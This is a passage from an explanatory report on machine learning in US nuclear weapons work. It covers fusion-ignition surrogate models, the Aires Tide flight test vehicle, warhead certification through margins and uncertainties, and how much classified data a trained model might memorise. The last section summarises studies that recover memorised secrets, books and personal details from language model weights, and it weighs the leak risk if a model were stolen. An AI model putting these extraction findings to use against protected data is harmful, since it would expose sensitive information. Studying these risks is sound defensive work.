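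The team's estimate before the shot seems to have been lower. LLNL's earlier account puts it at 50.2 per cent, against 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design. The abstract of a talk on the work, Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, also gives around 50 per cent a week before the experiment. Gizmodo, which interviewed the physicist Kelli Humbird, one of the paper's co-authors, reports that later changes to the physics in the model raised the figure from 50 to 70 per cent. The revised model may well be better, but the pre-shot figure is the one to judge the method by, because it's much easier to assign a high probability to something that has already happened.

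One success can't show whether a forecast of 50 per cent was right, and Humbird told LLNL that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". But the forecast was far higher than for the previous design, so the model had correctly identified an improvement. The energy released fell within the middle half of the predicted range, although near the top of it. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy matched the predictions too.

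A team led by the physicist Annie Kritcher designed the target without AI. They used the conventional simulation code HYDRA and their own judgement to decide on a thicker capsule. The machine learning team analysed the design afterwards and finished in late November, days before the shot. Their analysis gave the laboratory's leaders a reason for confidence, but the experiment would presumably have gone ahead without it.

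A method like this could be more useful when designers have to choose between options. Kustowski and colleagues used adapted surrogates to predict ignition probabilities of 74, 83 and 93 per cent for three untested designs. The design with the highest probability also had the least predicted variation from shot to shot. According to Humbird, the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, so ruling out a weak design in advance is valuable. However, Gizmodo reports that the statistical analysis took more than 30 million processor-hours, or about 3,400 years on a single processor.

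### Where surrogates fail

A network is trained to match the code at the training points, so the data don't constrain its predictions far outside them. The held-back runs won't reveal errors there, because they come from the same ranges as the training runs. Ron Oldfield, who managed a machine learning group at Sandia, said in the presentation *AI for Security* (2022) that models built purely from data need large training sets, lack robustness and do not generalise. For materials in nuclear weapons work, Sandia addressed this by keeping the traditional physics model and training a network only to correct its errors.

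Searching makes these errors worse. Suppose a surrogate is accurate for 999 designs in every 1,000 and badly overrates the other one. A search through a million designs will include about 1,000 overrated ones, which will rank near the top because the surrogate overrates them. Engineers therefore have to check a surprising result with the full code before they believe it, and a surrogate is least trustworthy for the most novel designs, which are the ones a designer might most want help with.

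A surrogate can be wrong near a sharp transition even inside its training range. In ignition, for example, a small change in the capsule can greatly change the energy output. If one training run falls just below the threshold and the next falls well above it, a network will tend to draw a smooth slope between them, though the real curve might stay flat and then jump. A low average error can hide this mistake because only a few test runs will land near the jump. Active learning helps by adding runs there, provided that at least one early run shows signs of the jump.

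The hardest problem is a shortage of experiments. Even a perfect surrogate reproduces the flaws of the code it imitates. Humbird told Gizmodo that fusion codes simplify the physics to finish in a reasonable time, can introduce errors of their own, and still take days to run. Only experiments can correct these flaws, because more simulations would come from the same code. Kustowski and colleagues count about ten full-scale shots a year with the real fuel.

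LLNL put the 2021 design's chance of ignition at 17.3 per cent, while the figure in slides by Kustowski and colleagues, from the same group at Livermore, is 7 per cent. When a model has only a handful of shots to learn from, reasonable changes to it can more than double the predicted chance. Warhead designers have about a thousand old nuclear tests to draw on but no new ones, and how much confidence they can place in a prediction is a matter for certification.

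### Newer methods and agents

Some recent fusion research tries to avoid these weaknesses or do without a surrogate altogether. *High-dimensional inverse design of inertial fusion implosions via differentiable simulation* (2026) does without one. Inverse design means working back from a desired result to the inputs that would produce it. A differentiable simulation calculates both a result and how that result would change if each input changed slightly, so an optimiser can improve a design without trying thousands of alternatives. This is most useful when a design has too many inputs for any practical set of training runs to cover. It would also leave no surrogate weights to steal, although the simulation code would still need protection.

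Other researchers are improving the backward step, which infers causes from measurements. *A joint diffusion approach to multi-modal inference in inertial confinement fusion* (2026) applies diffusion models to this step, using several types of fusion data together. Diffusion models are the kind of network behind many image generators.

Agents, such as those in Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant for fusion, save the designer's time instead. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* traces the project to 2019, when the physicist Jon Belof and his colleagues wondered what would happen if they combined AI with the physics of shock waves. Los Alamos and Sandia now take part, and NNSA's ASC programme funds the project.

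Engineers have long used simple scripts to rerun a simulation with different inputs. An agent is more useful when the problem changes and someone has to build a new simulation, decide what to vary and interpret the output. The table of computing hours above doesn't include this work, which may take up much of the time in a real project.

### Aires Tide

NNSA's best-known claim about time saved is that its flight test vehicle, Aires Tide, was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing" (NNSA, 2026). The cone-shaped vehicle measures the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. In May 2026 the laboratories dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and NNSA called both tests successful.

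According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, when the work would normally take about two years. That is nearly five times faster, compared with NNSA's figure of seven. NNSA may have a different baseline, but it hasn't published one. The May drops came after those five months. NNSA presents Aires Tide as a product of the Genesis Mission, but the work began before President Trump signed the Genesis order in late November. The vehicles that flew were also smaller versions of the 11-foot cone NNSA displayed in Washington.

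The engineers used the AI to shape the inside of the vehicle, place sensors and other components, and help the structure cope with heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI model to its simulation tools. If an engineer wanted to hold the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Turner said that engineers might otherwise spend 99 per cent of their time on the setup, though he probably did not mean the figure literally.

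Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer modelled the heat flow and vibration for Aires Tide, and nobody involved has described a surrogate replacing it. Aires Tide is therefore evidence that a language model can usefully operate engineering software, but it isn't an example of the surrogate method and provides little evidence about whether a network can replace a weapons code.

Much of the saving probably came from 3D printing. NNSA's comparison is with traditional manufacturing, and Deborah Frincke, a Sandia deputy director, linked the fifteenfold saving to producing the vehicles in weeks. The team printed the body as seven nested pieces, all at once, in less than six days. Turner said that standard manufacturing would have taken "forever" and cost much more. In *From Stewardship to Transformation*, a collection edited by Roberts (2025), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, makes the general point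 that printing a complicated shape as a single component removes assembly steps and places where it might fail.

AI can't explain all of the speed either. Suppose that design normally takes half of the two years. Even if AI had reduced the design time to nothing, the rest would still have taken a year, so to finish in five months the team also had to build and test much faster.

The team also worked in an unusual way, and perhaps under looser rules. Turner called the project "a crazy variation from our typical way of doing things". Roberts's collection describes a wider change in the weapons complex, from avoiding risk to managing it. A prototype is a good place to take risks because, if a printed test vehicle breaks, the engineers lose some money but learn from the failure. The team recovered only one of the two vehicles it dropped and still counted the flights as a success.

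NNSA could separate these causes by giving two teams the same printer and the same rules and letting only one of them use AI. It hasn't reported such a comparison. Turner says the team has data for comparing cost and time with earlier projects, but those comparisons would still mix the effects of AI, printing and a faster process. Printing probably explains most of the lower cost, and AI probably explains some of the shorter design time.

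*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, by the NNSA administrator (Williams, 2026), presents Aires Tide as a template for responding quickly to new military needs, including with weapons beyond those now planned. The AI was a commercial model that its developer licensed to the laboratories with safeguards adjusted for national security work. Williams argues that the ability to field tailored nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own. Rivals might equally speed up their own programmes, a possibility that Williams mentions but dismisses.

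Williams concedes that thermonuclear warheads have "unforgiving engineering requirements" and take years to develop. Aires Tide didn't have to meet those requirements because Sandia built it as a demonstrator, not for production. Nobody had to certify that it would work after decades in storage, and its designers could test whether it flew by dropping it from a balloon.

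## Can machine learning help certify a warhead without a nuclear test?

The test moratorium prevents engineers from testing a warhead as they tested Aires Tide, so the people who certify warheads must rely on calculations, smaller experiments and old test records. Machine learning can help with much of this work, but a network's prediction would be weak evidence for the final judgement because only a nuclear explosion could fully check the prediction.

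### Who vouches for a warhead

A laboratory certifies a new warhead or one that engineers have changed. Officials then reassess every warhead type in the stockpile each year. The rules are in *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, a chapter that Congress added to the U.S. Code in December 2025. By 1 December, the heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces must each report on the warheads they are responsible for. They must state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and, if so, why nothing else would resolve it. The reports then go unaltered to the president, who forwards them to Congress, in classified form throughout. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found in 2007 that the process took about 14 months, so each year's assessment had to begin before the previous one ended.

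Each laboratory head must also have a "red team", with experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the findings. NNSA may add teams from the rival design laboratory, and these teams get all the test data and do their own calculations. The laboratory heads must also comment on whether their scientific tools are adequate, which would presumably include any AI model used in the assessment.

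A machine learning result would be one more piece of evidence for the experts who certify a warhead. Miller (2025), a former Livermore director who was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests, describes certification as a statement of confidence by experts who have considered all the evidence. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller writes that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", because even when testing was allowed, there were too few tests to cover the conditions a weapon might meet.

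### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised much of this evidence with a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, or QMU. It divides a weapon's operation into steps, or "performance gates". At each gate some quantity has to reach a threshold, or the weapon may fail. The National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* (2009) judged QMU sound and valuable but found that the laboratories had not identified all the margins that matter.

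Suppose that a part needs 100 units of something to work, and the least that designers expect it to receive is 120. The margin, M, is the difference between them, which is 20. Neither number is exact, so the designers also estimate a combined uncertainty, U. If U is 10, then:

M/U = 20/10 = 2

A ratio far above 1 justifies confidence, and a ratio near 1 means the gate needs careful examination. The Academies suggested aiming for ratios above about 3 for new warheads.

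Now suppose that the figure of 120 came from a surrogate instead of the weapons code, and that the surrogate could be wrong by 5. This is an additional uncertainty. Brady (2026), in *Inverse UQ with ML Models*, lists the error from imitating a code separately from the flaws in the code's own physics. If the surrogate's error is independent of the others, they will sometimes partly cancel, and the usual rule is to add their squares:

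U = √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2, so M/U ≈ 1.8

If the errors might all point in the same direction, the cautious choice is to add them directly. This raises U to 15 and lowers the ratio to 1.3. The National Academies add uncertainties directly in a simple example, but warn that this may not be valid for a more complex system. The same surrogate therefore lowers the ratio by about a tenth or by a third, depending on what is assumed about the errors, and that assumption needs to be justified.

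### When faster sampling helps

Laboratories accept this extra error because a surrogate allows many more runs. They estimate U by running a code repeatedly with different plausible values for whatever they don't know exactly, and a slow code allows only a few runs. Suppose the original U of 10 had two independent parts, 6 from having too few runs and 8 from everything else. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a surrogate that allows 100 times as many would cut the 6 to 0.6. Whether U falls overall depends on how accurate the surrogate is.

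| Method | Error from too few runs | Surrogate error | Everything else | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 6 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Accurate surrogate | 0.6 | 2 | 8 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Middling surrogate | 0.6 | 5 | 8 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Poor surrogate | 0.6 | 9 | 8 | 12.1 | 1.7 |

The surrogate helps if its own error is smaller than the sampling error it removes, which is about 6 here. Even a perfect surrogate could not raise the ratio above 2.5, because the remaining 8 comes from sources such as imperfect physics and differences between manufactured parts, which running the same code more often doesn't change.

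Extra runs can also raise U, because a large sample may catch a rare combination of flaws that a small one misses. The assessment is then better, even though it makes the warhead look worse.

Fast sampling can reduce the 8 only by letting scientists compare a huge number of possible settings with old test results and discard those that don't fit, much as the Livermore team did with its disappointing fusion shots. But this works only where test results exist, and the National Academies point out that designers rarely conducted nuclear tests near the thresholds where a weapon starts to fail. Knowledge of those thresholds therefore depends heavily on the codes.

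### Jobs that need less proof

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), and the more of them a use meets, the better. The article is mostly about command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order the use of nuclear weapons. It doesn't discuss certification, but the conditions are easy to apply to it.

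| Lin's condition | Screening parts for defects | Judging that a warhead will work |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually, if people also check | No |
| Industry does something similar | Yes | Only for the non-nuclear parts |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes |
| There is a clear right answer to compare with | Yes, by examining the part | Not without a nuclear test |
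| Work can continue if the AI fails | Yes | Yes, with the codes |
| Something can limit the damage from a failure | Yes, a further inspection | Partly, with other types of warhead |

Oldfield (2023) describes defect screening of this kind at Sandia, with AI helping to inspect parts in real time. Suppose that 10 parts in a batch of 1,000 are defective, and the software flags 95 per cent of the bad parts and 5 per cent of the good ones. Inspectors would then check about 59 parts instead of 1,000, but the software would miss an average of one defective part every two batches. The software is a clear gain if it adds a check to the existing inspections. If it replaces them, the factory needs much better evidence that the miss rate is right. Oldfield notes that Sandia makes unique parts in small quantities, so there are few examples to measure that rate with.

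A model can also rank inspection records by how unusual they are, and a person then reads the top ones. The model may rank a record of a real problem too low for anyone to read, so staff should check a random sample of the low-ranked records as well.

Choosing experiments may be the safest use of machine learning, because the answer still comes from real measurements. A poor suggestion wastes time and money, perhaps a lot of money, but doesn't make those measurements wrong.

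But results from the less demanding jobs can still affect the verdict. In Roberts's collection, Livermore's Kim Budil describes a project that used sensors on a manufacturing machine to build a digital copy of a part as it was actually made. Designers could use such copies in certification simulations instead of the original drawings. If AI interpreted the sensor readings, its mistakes would enter those simulations. Someone would need to record which inputs came from an AI model and how large its errors might be.

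Sandia National Laboratories uses its Predictive Capability Maturity Model to decide how much evidence a simulation needs. Expert judgement may be enough for early exploratory work, while certification demands the most rigorous checks. Sandia's *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* describes an ASC-funded project to develop similar checks for machine learning predictions based on scarce or expensive experimental data. The project's existence suggests that the laboratories do not consider the problem solved.

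### Can a network carry the verdict?

Lin argues for caution because machine learning finds statistical patterns, which don't explain what causes what. People also generally can't interpret the numbers inside a large network, so they can't trace how it gets from input to output. They can recognise a bad answer only by comparing it with a result known to be true, which for a warhead would ultimately have to come from a nuclear explosion.

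Lin's objection is weaker against a surrogate, because an engineer can check the surrogate against the full code. The code is built from physical laws, so a physicist can also investigate why it predicts a failure. The code may still be wrong about the real warhead, but that problem existed before machine learning. The objection is stronger against a network trained directly on experiments, or one that corrects a code's errors, because there is no separate code to check the network against.

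The laboratories do not seem to have replied to Lin directly, but their directors set out their approach later in 2025. Budil writes in Roberts's collection that human expertise remains essential. In this account, confidence in a warhead comes from physics models scientists have checked against past nuclear tests and precise new experiments. AI helps people find old records and search for designs. NNSA's 2023 strategy set similar limits on AI's role.

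That answers part of Lin's concern, but Lin also warns that people tend to defer to computers, and that a person whose only information comes from an AI system has no real basis for disagreeing with it. Miller names overconfidence as the main risk for the laboratories even without AI. A red team can catch a surrogate's mistake by rerunning the code or designing its own experiment, but probably not by consulting the same surrogate. The three laboratories have already trained a language model, Chandler, together. If they also shared their surrogates, the rival teams that the law provides for would be less independent than they look.

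Outside reviewers have mostly been cautious. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that NNSA could not dismiss AI, but that it would most likely complement traditional physics-based simulation, which would remain the core. The panel called the deterrent "too important to rely solely" on AI or quantum computing, both of which it considered unproven. It recommended more research into AI for predictive science, including methods that give the confidence NNSA needs. It also found that assessing margins and uncertainties would require more computing than the first exascale machines could supply.

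AI has improved greatly since that report, which predates the reasoning models now running at Los Alamos, and "unproven" is no longer a fair description of AI in general. The panel's caution about certification holds up better, because the number of nuclear tests to check a model against has not grown. A more capable model can make better use of the old records, find errors in a code or propose a better experiment, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has taken.

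JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, has studied certification several times. Eardley led its 2005 review of QMU. In 2007, Congress concluded from JASON's report on a proposed new warhead that there were "significant systemic gaps" in how NNSA certified weapons. In its 2023 strategy, NNSA acknowledges a JASON letter study on AI, which does not seem to be public.

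A newer JASON report, on ageing plutonium, is closely tied to M/U because it defines the lifetime of a warhead's plutonium core as ending when ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin (JASON, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, JASON urged NNSA to speed up construction of Scorpius, a machine that will take X-ray images of subcritical plutonium experiments. Its measurements could reduce uncertainty that extra computing cannot. NNSA released a summary of the JASON report in August and withheld the full version.

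Miller wants Congress to require a broad external review of the whole basis for confidence in the stockpile, with access to the classified data, and writes that the last one was in 1999. Such a review would be a good place to examine how the laboratories use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that NNSA and several defence agencies write a standard method for assessing the risks of AI in stockpile stewardship.

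### Would better models remove the reasons to test?

Supporters of the test moratorium might hope that AI will further reduce the need for explosive tests, as simulation already has. Miller describes how, for decades, calculations of old tests seemed to show energy going missing. Scientists solved the problem after testing ended, through better theory, better simulations and new experiments. In the testing era, designers often had to adjust a code separately for each test, even within one family of warheads. Today's codes can match whole categories of warhead, often without much adjustment, although no single approach yet reproduces the entire test record.

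Many officials think nuclear tests are unnecessary. In Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026), Admiral Richard Correll supports the latest certification of the arsenal. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), former NNSA head Jill Hruby thinks very small nuclear tests would provide more information but stewardship doesn't need them.

However, this confidence came from conventional codes and experiments, mostly before machine learning played much of a part. Nobody has publicly identified a problem that machine learning resolved and that would otherwise have required a nuclear test. The technical case for testing was already weak before AI, and AI may help to keep it weak.

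A better model is unlikely to change the dissenters' minds, because people who already distrust a physics code will hardly be reassured by a network trained to imitate it. Mark Schneider, whose 2025 paper Miller answers, compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flying them, and calls certification a "quasi-political exercise" in which the laboratories have vested interests. Miller replies that no one ever tested warheads often enough to measure their reliability statistically, and that a return to testing would probably cost well over $1.6 billion a year. Miller warned Congress in 1992 against further limits on testing, and this change of position makes the defence more persuasive than it would be from a lifelong supporter of the moratorium.

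The recent pressure to test has also come mainly from concern about other countries' testing, not from doubts about American warheads. President Trump's order cited other countries' testing programmes, and in February 2026 a State Department official accused China of very small nuclear tests. No improvement in American simulation would address that complaint. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that the planned tests are not nuclear explosions, according to the American Institute of Physics.

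The law would not stop the president from ordering a test either. It bans underground tests unless another country conducts one after September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes requiring a formal finding of technical need before any test. Under such a rule, the quality of the models would matter much more, because a president could no longer order a test for purely political reasons.

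### Designs far from the test record

But AI could also produce designs that nobody can certify without a test. Miller considers stewardship valid "as long as the modifications are well grounded" in past tests and have enough margin. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, which examined a replacement warhead that Congress declined to fund, similarly concluded that a new warhead would have to be "close" to designs that had worked in tests, and preferably lie between two of them. New features could introduce new ways to fail.

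The laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness. The Academies didn't offer one, but they mentioned some statistical measures that the laboratories might adapt, including the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x lists the features of the new design, μ is the average of the tested designs, and S describes how those features vary among them. The formula gives more weight to changes in features that hardly varied among the tested designs. If those designs typically differ by 10 units in one feature and by 1 unit in another, a change of 5 units is half the usual variation in the first and five times the usual variation in the second. The measure doesn't distinguish changes towards a failure threshold from changes away from it, and it can't compare a feature that no tested design had.

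An AI search program could use a measure like this to stay near the tested designs, but part of its appeal is that it can search beyond them. Budil writes that design tools can evaluate thousands of configurations and find solutions that traditional methods might have missed, and that physics models allow confident predictions about configurations nobody has physically tested. Miller's experience gives some reason to doubt such predictions. He recalls joining a project in 1974 whose design used new concepts that the available tools could not handle. The design did not perform as expected. The team then produced a completely different design and tested it successfully about four months later, which today's designers could not do without a nuclear test.

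How easy a design is to certify depends partly on what the designers ask the program to optimise. If they ask for the lightest design with a predicted M/U of at least 1, the program will tend to return one with a ratio of almost exactly 1, because it can trade any spare margin for lower weight. A small error in the surrogate could then mean that the design fails. If they ask for the largest M/U and accept a heavier weapon, the program will move away from the thresholds, and the design should be easier to certify. Using AI therefore doesn't have to create new reasons to test, but it would make it easy to generate designs that create such reasons.

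The law offers some protection here because changes to the stockpile must be "well understood and certifiable" without a return to underground testing, which should rule out a design that only an explosion could validate. DOE also needs specific authorisation from Congress to take a new or modified weapon beyond the early study phases, so legislators could ask how far a design departs from the test record before the laboratories spend much on it.

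## How much weapon design knowledge would a trained model contain?

No public study has measured how much a model trained on nuclear weapons data would reveal. NNSA's 2023 strategy includes plans for such models but no test of what they might leak, and anyone who ran that test would presumably classify the result. Any estimate must therefore be inferred from other fields, mostly from experiments with phone numbers, medical cases and novels.

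A model can *memorise* a particular training example, storing it in its weights in a form that someone can recover. It can also *generalise*, learning a pattern that runs through many examples. Privacy researchers mostly worry about memorisation. A hospital's model, for example, does no harm by learning what pneumonia looks like, as long as it doesn't reveal who has it. In weapons work, the pattern can be as secret as any single record. A model that never repeated a line of a classified report could still reveal how a design responds to a change.

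### Surrogates and physics models

A surrogate contains mostly patterns that relate a design to its simulated behavior. Someone with the file can enter a design and get roughly the answer the weapons code would give, including how the result changes if a part is thicker or a material is older. NNSA says surrogates run up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation with little loss of accuracy, and a stolen copy would run just as fast. The thief would have the results of a great deal of supercomputer time without needing the code, the supercomputer or the people who know how to use them.

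The file would not contain the code's physics, so the thief couldn't change its assumptions or vary anything the engineers had held fixed. The model's answers would become unreliable outside the training range and near sharp transitions, and the thief would have no full code to check them against. A bare file of weights may not show which input is a thickness and which is a temperature, but engineers usually keep that information close to the model. The choice of inputs and ranges also shows which quantities designers think matter and roughly where they expect good designs to lie.

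Some surrogates would hold much more than others. A surrogate for one component covers a narrow question, but NNSA's strategy also proposes "digital twins" of full weapon systems, which engineers would calibrate with inspection data. A twin would describe a particular weapon in service and forecast its ageing.

A physics foundation model has wider coverage but usually less detail about any one device. A model trained only on open simulations learns general behaviour, such as how shock waves travel through a metal, that a competent physicist could get from public codes. NNSA suggests using open models where its own data resemble open science, and gives materials as an example.

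Fine-tuning on classified experiments would add knowledge of how particular materials behave under conditions that few countries can produce. How much it adds depends on how accurate the open model already was. The classified data would change little if the open model predicted a material's response to within 1 per cent, but if it was wrong by 30 per cent, the fine-tuned weights would contain a valuable correction. The weights would not contain a warhead design unless the training data included simulations of one.

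The best measurements of memorisation come from language models, and they may not carry over to models that output pressures and temperatures. This uncertainty matters less for surrogates, because someone who steals one can use the patterns it learned without recovering any of the simulation runs it was trained on.

### What language models memorise

A language model fine-tuned on classified documents could repeat passages from them, or answer questions by combining facts from several. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that, in ordinary language models, memorisation rises in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size and of the number of times a passage appears in the training data. According to *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a tenfold increase in model size raised memorisation by 19 percentage points.

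Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They inserted book passages, made-up biographies and other test material into this text. They chose at random how often each item would appear, from 0 to 256 times, to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the item itself.

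When the smaller body of training text contained 16 copies of a person's biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing personal detail to a questioner who already had most of the biography. A questioner who had only the person's name did much worse. This suggests that a foreign weapons programme with partial knowledge would get more out of a stolen model than an outsider with none. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger body of text, and the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one.

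The timing also mattered. The finished model did not retain text inserted only in the first quarter of training, while text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to recover than text spread throughout. Classified documents used for fine-tuning would come at the end of training, when text is easiest to recover.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied fine-tuning directly. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers into 75,000 other training examples, repeated each one between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models. Then they checked whether each model would produce the secret when given the text that came before it. In an additional run with Google's Gemma-2-2B, they used the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition:

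| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The threshold varied a lot between models. From Gemma-3-1B, the researchers recovered almost nothing at 10 copies and 62 per cent at 50.

A fact that appears only once in the training data may still be extractable from the model. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports recovery rates of 33.5 per cent for phone numbers that appeared once in the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.2-1B and 44.8 per cent for those in another small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Noor and colleagues recovered little from the same Llama model when the data contained few copies of a secret. The two tests used different data and probably different training settings.

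Those settings can make a large difference. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, varied them one at a time on student essays, job applications and medical cases. Smaller datasets and higher learning rates increased memorisation. It also kept rising long after the model had stopped improving on new text, so stopping early prevented much of it but not all. They found no consistent effect of model size when training stopped at the best point. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that larger models reproduced more sensitive data overall. The effect of size therefore seems less certain for fine-tuning than for the original training, but small size alone does not make a model safe.

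In one of the job-application experiments, each invented applicant had a number calculated by a hidden rule from details in the file. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers, but when it was too hard to learn, they stored the numbers one by one. A warhead document would contain both quantities that follow from known physics, which a model wouldn't need to memorise, and tolerances that someone settled by trial and error, which it would. If a rule is secret, learning it is no safer than memorising the numbers, because anyone with the model can then calculate them all.

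### Whole books and reworded facts

Someone with a copy of the weights can examine a model more closely than a customer who can only send it questions. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models for memorised text from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered large parts of some books from commercial models available in 2025, although most of their tests yielded a tenth of the book or less.

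A model with a low average rate of memorisation can therefore still reproduce an important document in full. A laboratory that tested a random sample of its documents might find almost no memorisation and miss that document. Statistical checks that need little compute don't solve this problem either. Noor and colleagues tried three scores that can indicate whether a model has seen an example in training. The best was only moderately good at predicting which secrets they could recover.

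Deleting duplicate documents would help, but perhaps not much. Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that they reworded for each repetition, and they could still recover the personal details. At high levels of repetition, the larger model was better at answering from a name alone after training on reworded text than on exact copies. Weapons archives probably repeat many facts in different words, since a test plan, a test report and a later review may all describe the same device. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that word-for-word memorisation does not necessarily predict what someone can learn by asking plain questions. A check for copied sentences could therefore miss a model that gives the same facts in different words.

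Even so, the documents themselves would be more useful to a thief than the model. Wei and colleagues found that a model may keep one fact from a document and lose another, and a language model will often fill the gap with a plausible but false answer. A thief would need to distinguish the true answers from the false ones. The phone-number study separated correct numbers from wrong guesses with considerable success, so false answers provide only limited protection.

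Weapons records meet most of the conditions that increase memorisation. They are scarce compared with web text, they contain exact figures that no simple rule predicts, and the same figures recur in many reports. An assistant for weapons designers would also be meant to retain the facts in these records. If it answers from its weights, any training method that kept those facts out of the weights would also make it useless to the designers.

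### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a language model can memorise in total: about 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer. They trained small models on random sequences of symbols. Random data have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence contained 64 symbols, chosen from a set of 2,048, and therefore carried 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. For N sequences, the amount memorised is:

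M = 704N − L

L is the number of bits someone with the model would still need to write down all the sequences. If the model learned nothing, L is 704N and M is zero. If it memorised everything, L is close to zero.

A model with 1 million weights, storing 3.6 bits in each, could hold 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 sequences. It could store all of a training set of 1,000 sequences, but only about 5 per cent of a set of 100,000. Small datasets are the worst case partly because no other data takes up the space. Morris and colleagues saw the same effect with real text. When the training set was very small, they could recover every passage they tested, and the proportion they could recover fell as the set grew.

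At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would hold at most 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is roughly 1.2 million pages of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page.

This limit is uncertain. The largest model in the capacity test had 20 million weights, and a model with 8 billion is 400 times larger. Morris and colleagues also describe their measurement as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. The only certain ceiling is the file size, about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Other estimates of capacity are lower than theirs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar test, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 2. For 8 billion weights, those rates would give 0.8 and 2 gigabytes.

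Which estimate is right hardly matters for secrecy. A specification made up of 1,000 four-digit numbers, for example, would need about 13 bits per number, or less than 2 kilobytes in total, which is about two millionths of even the lowest estimate. A model could retain the full specification while losing nearly everything else in its training data, or lose it and fill its capacity with grammar and unrelated documents. Total capacity therefore doesn't show whether a model contains the specification.

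Engineers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, as Noor and colleagues did. If the 3.6-bit rate applied to the extra weights too, a set of 20 million could hold 9 megabytes, or about 3,000 pages.

### Differential privacy

The National Academies asked whether any training method can guarantee mathematically that sensitive information will not leak. The nearest thing to such a guarantee is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Suppose that D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one example, A is a training method that involves some randomness, and S is any set of models that it might produce. The method is differentially private if:

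Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If both were 0, the model could learn nothing from the example. If ε is 0.1, including the example can raise the probability of any outcome by about 11 per cent. If ε is 5, it can raise the probability by a factor of 148, so an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance could become one with a 15 per cent chance. The guarantee covers the worst possible case, and real leakage is often much lower.

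Engineers usually achieve this by capping how much each example can change the weights and then adding random noise. Noor and colleagues trained their four models this way with ε set to 5. In 9,600 attempts, they recovered no secrets, not even those with 50 copies. Capping without noise was much less reliable, and it made matters worse for one model.

The protection made the models much less accurate. The table shows their accuracy on two of the tasks they were being trained for: sorting news stories into four topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on the news task and 33 per cent on the sentence task.

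| Model | News, ordinary training | News, with privacy | Sentences, ordinary training | Sentences, with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 78% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
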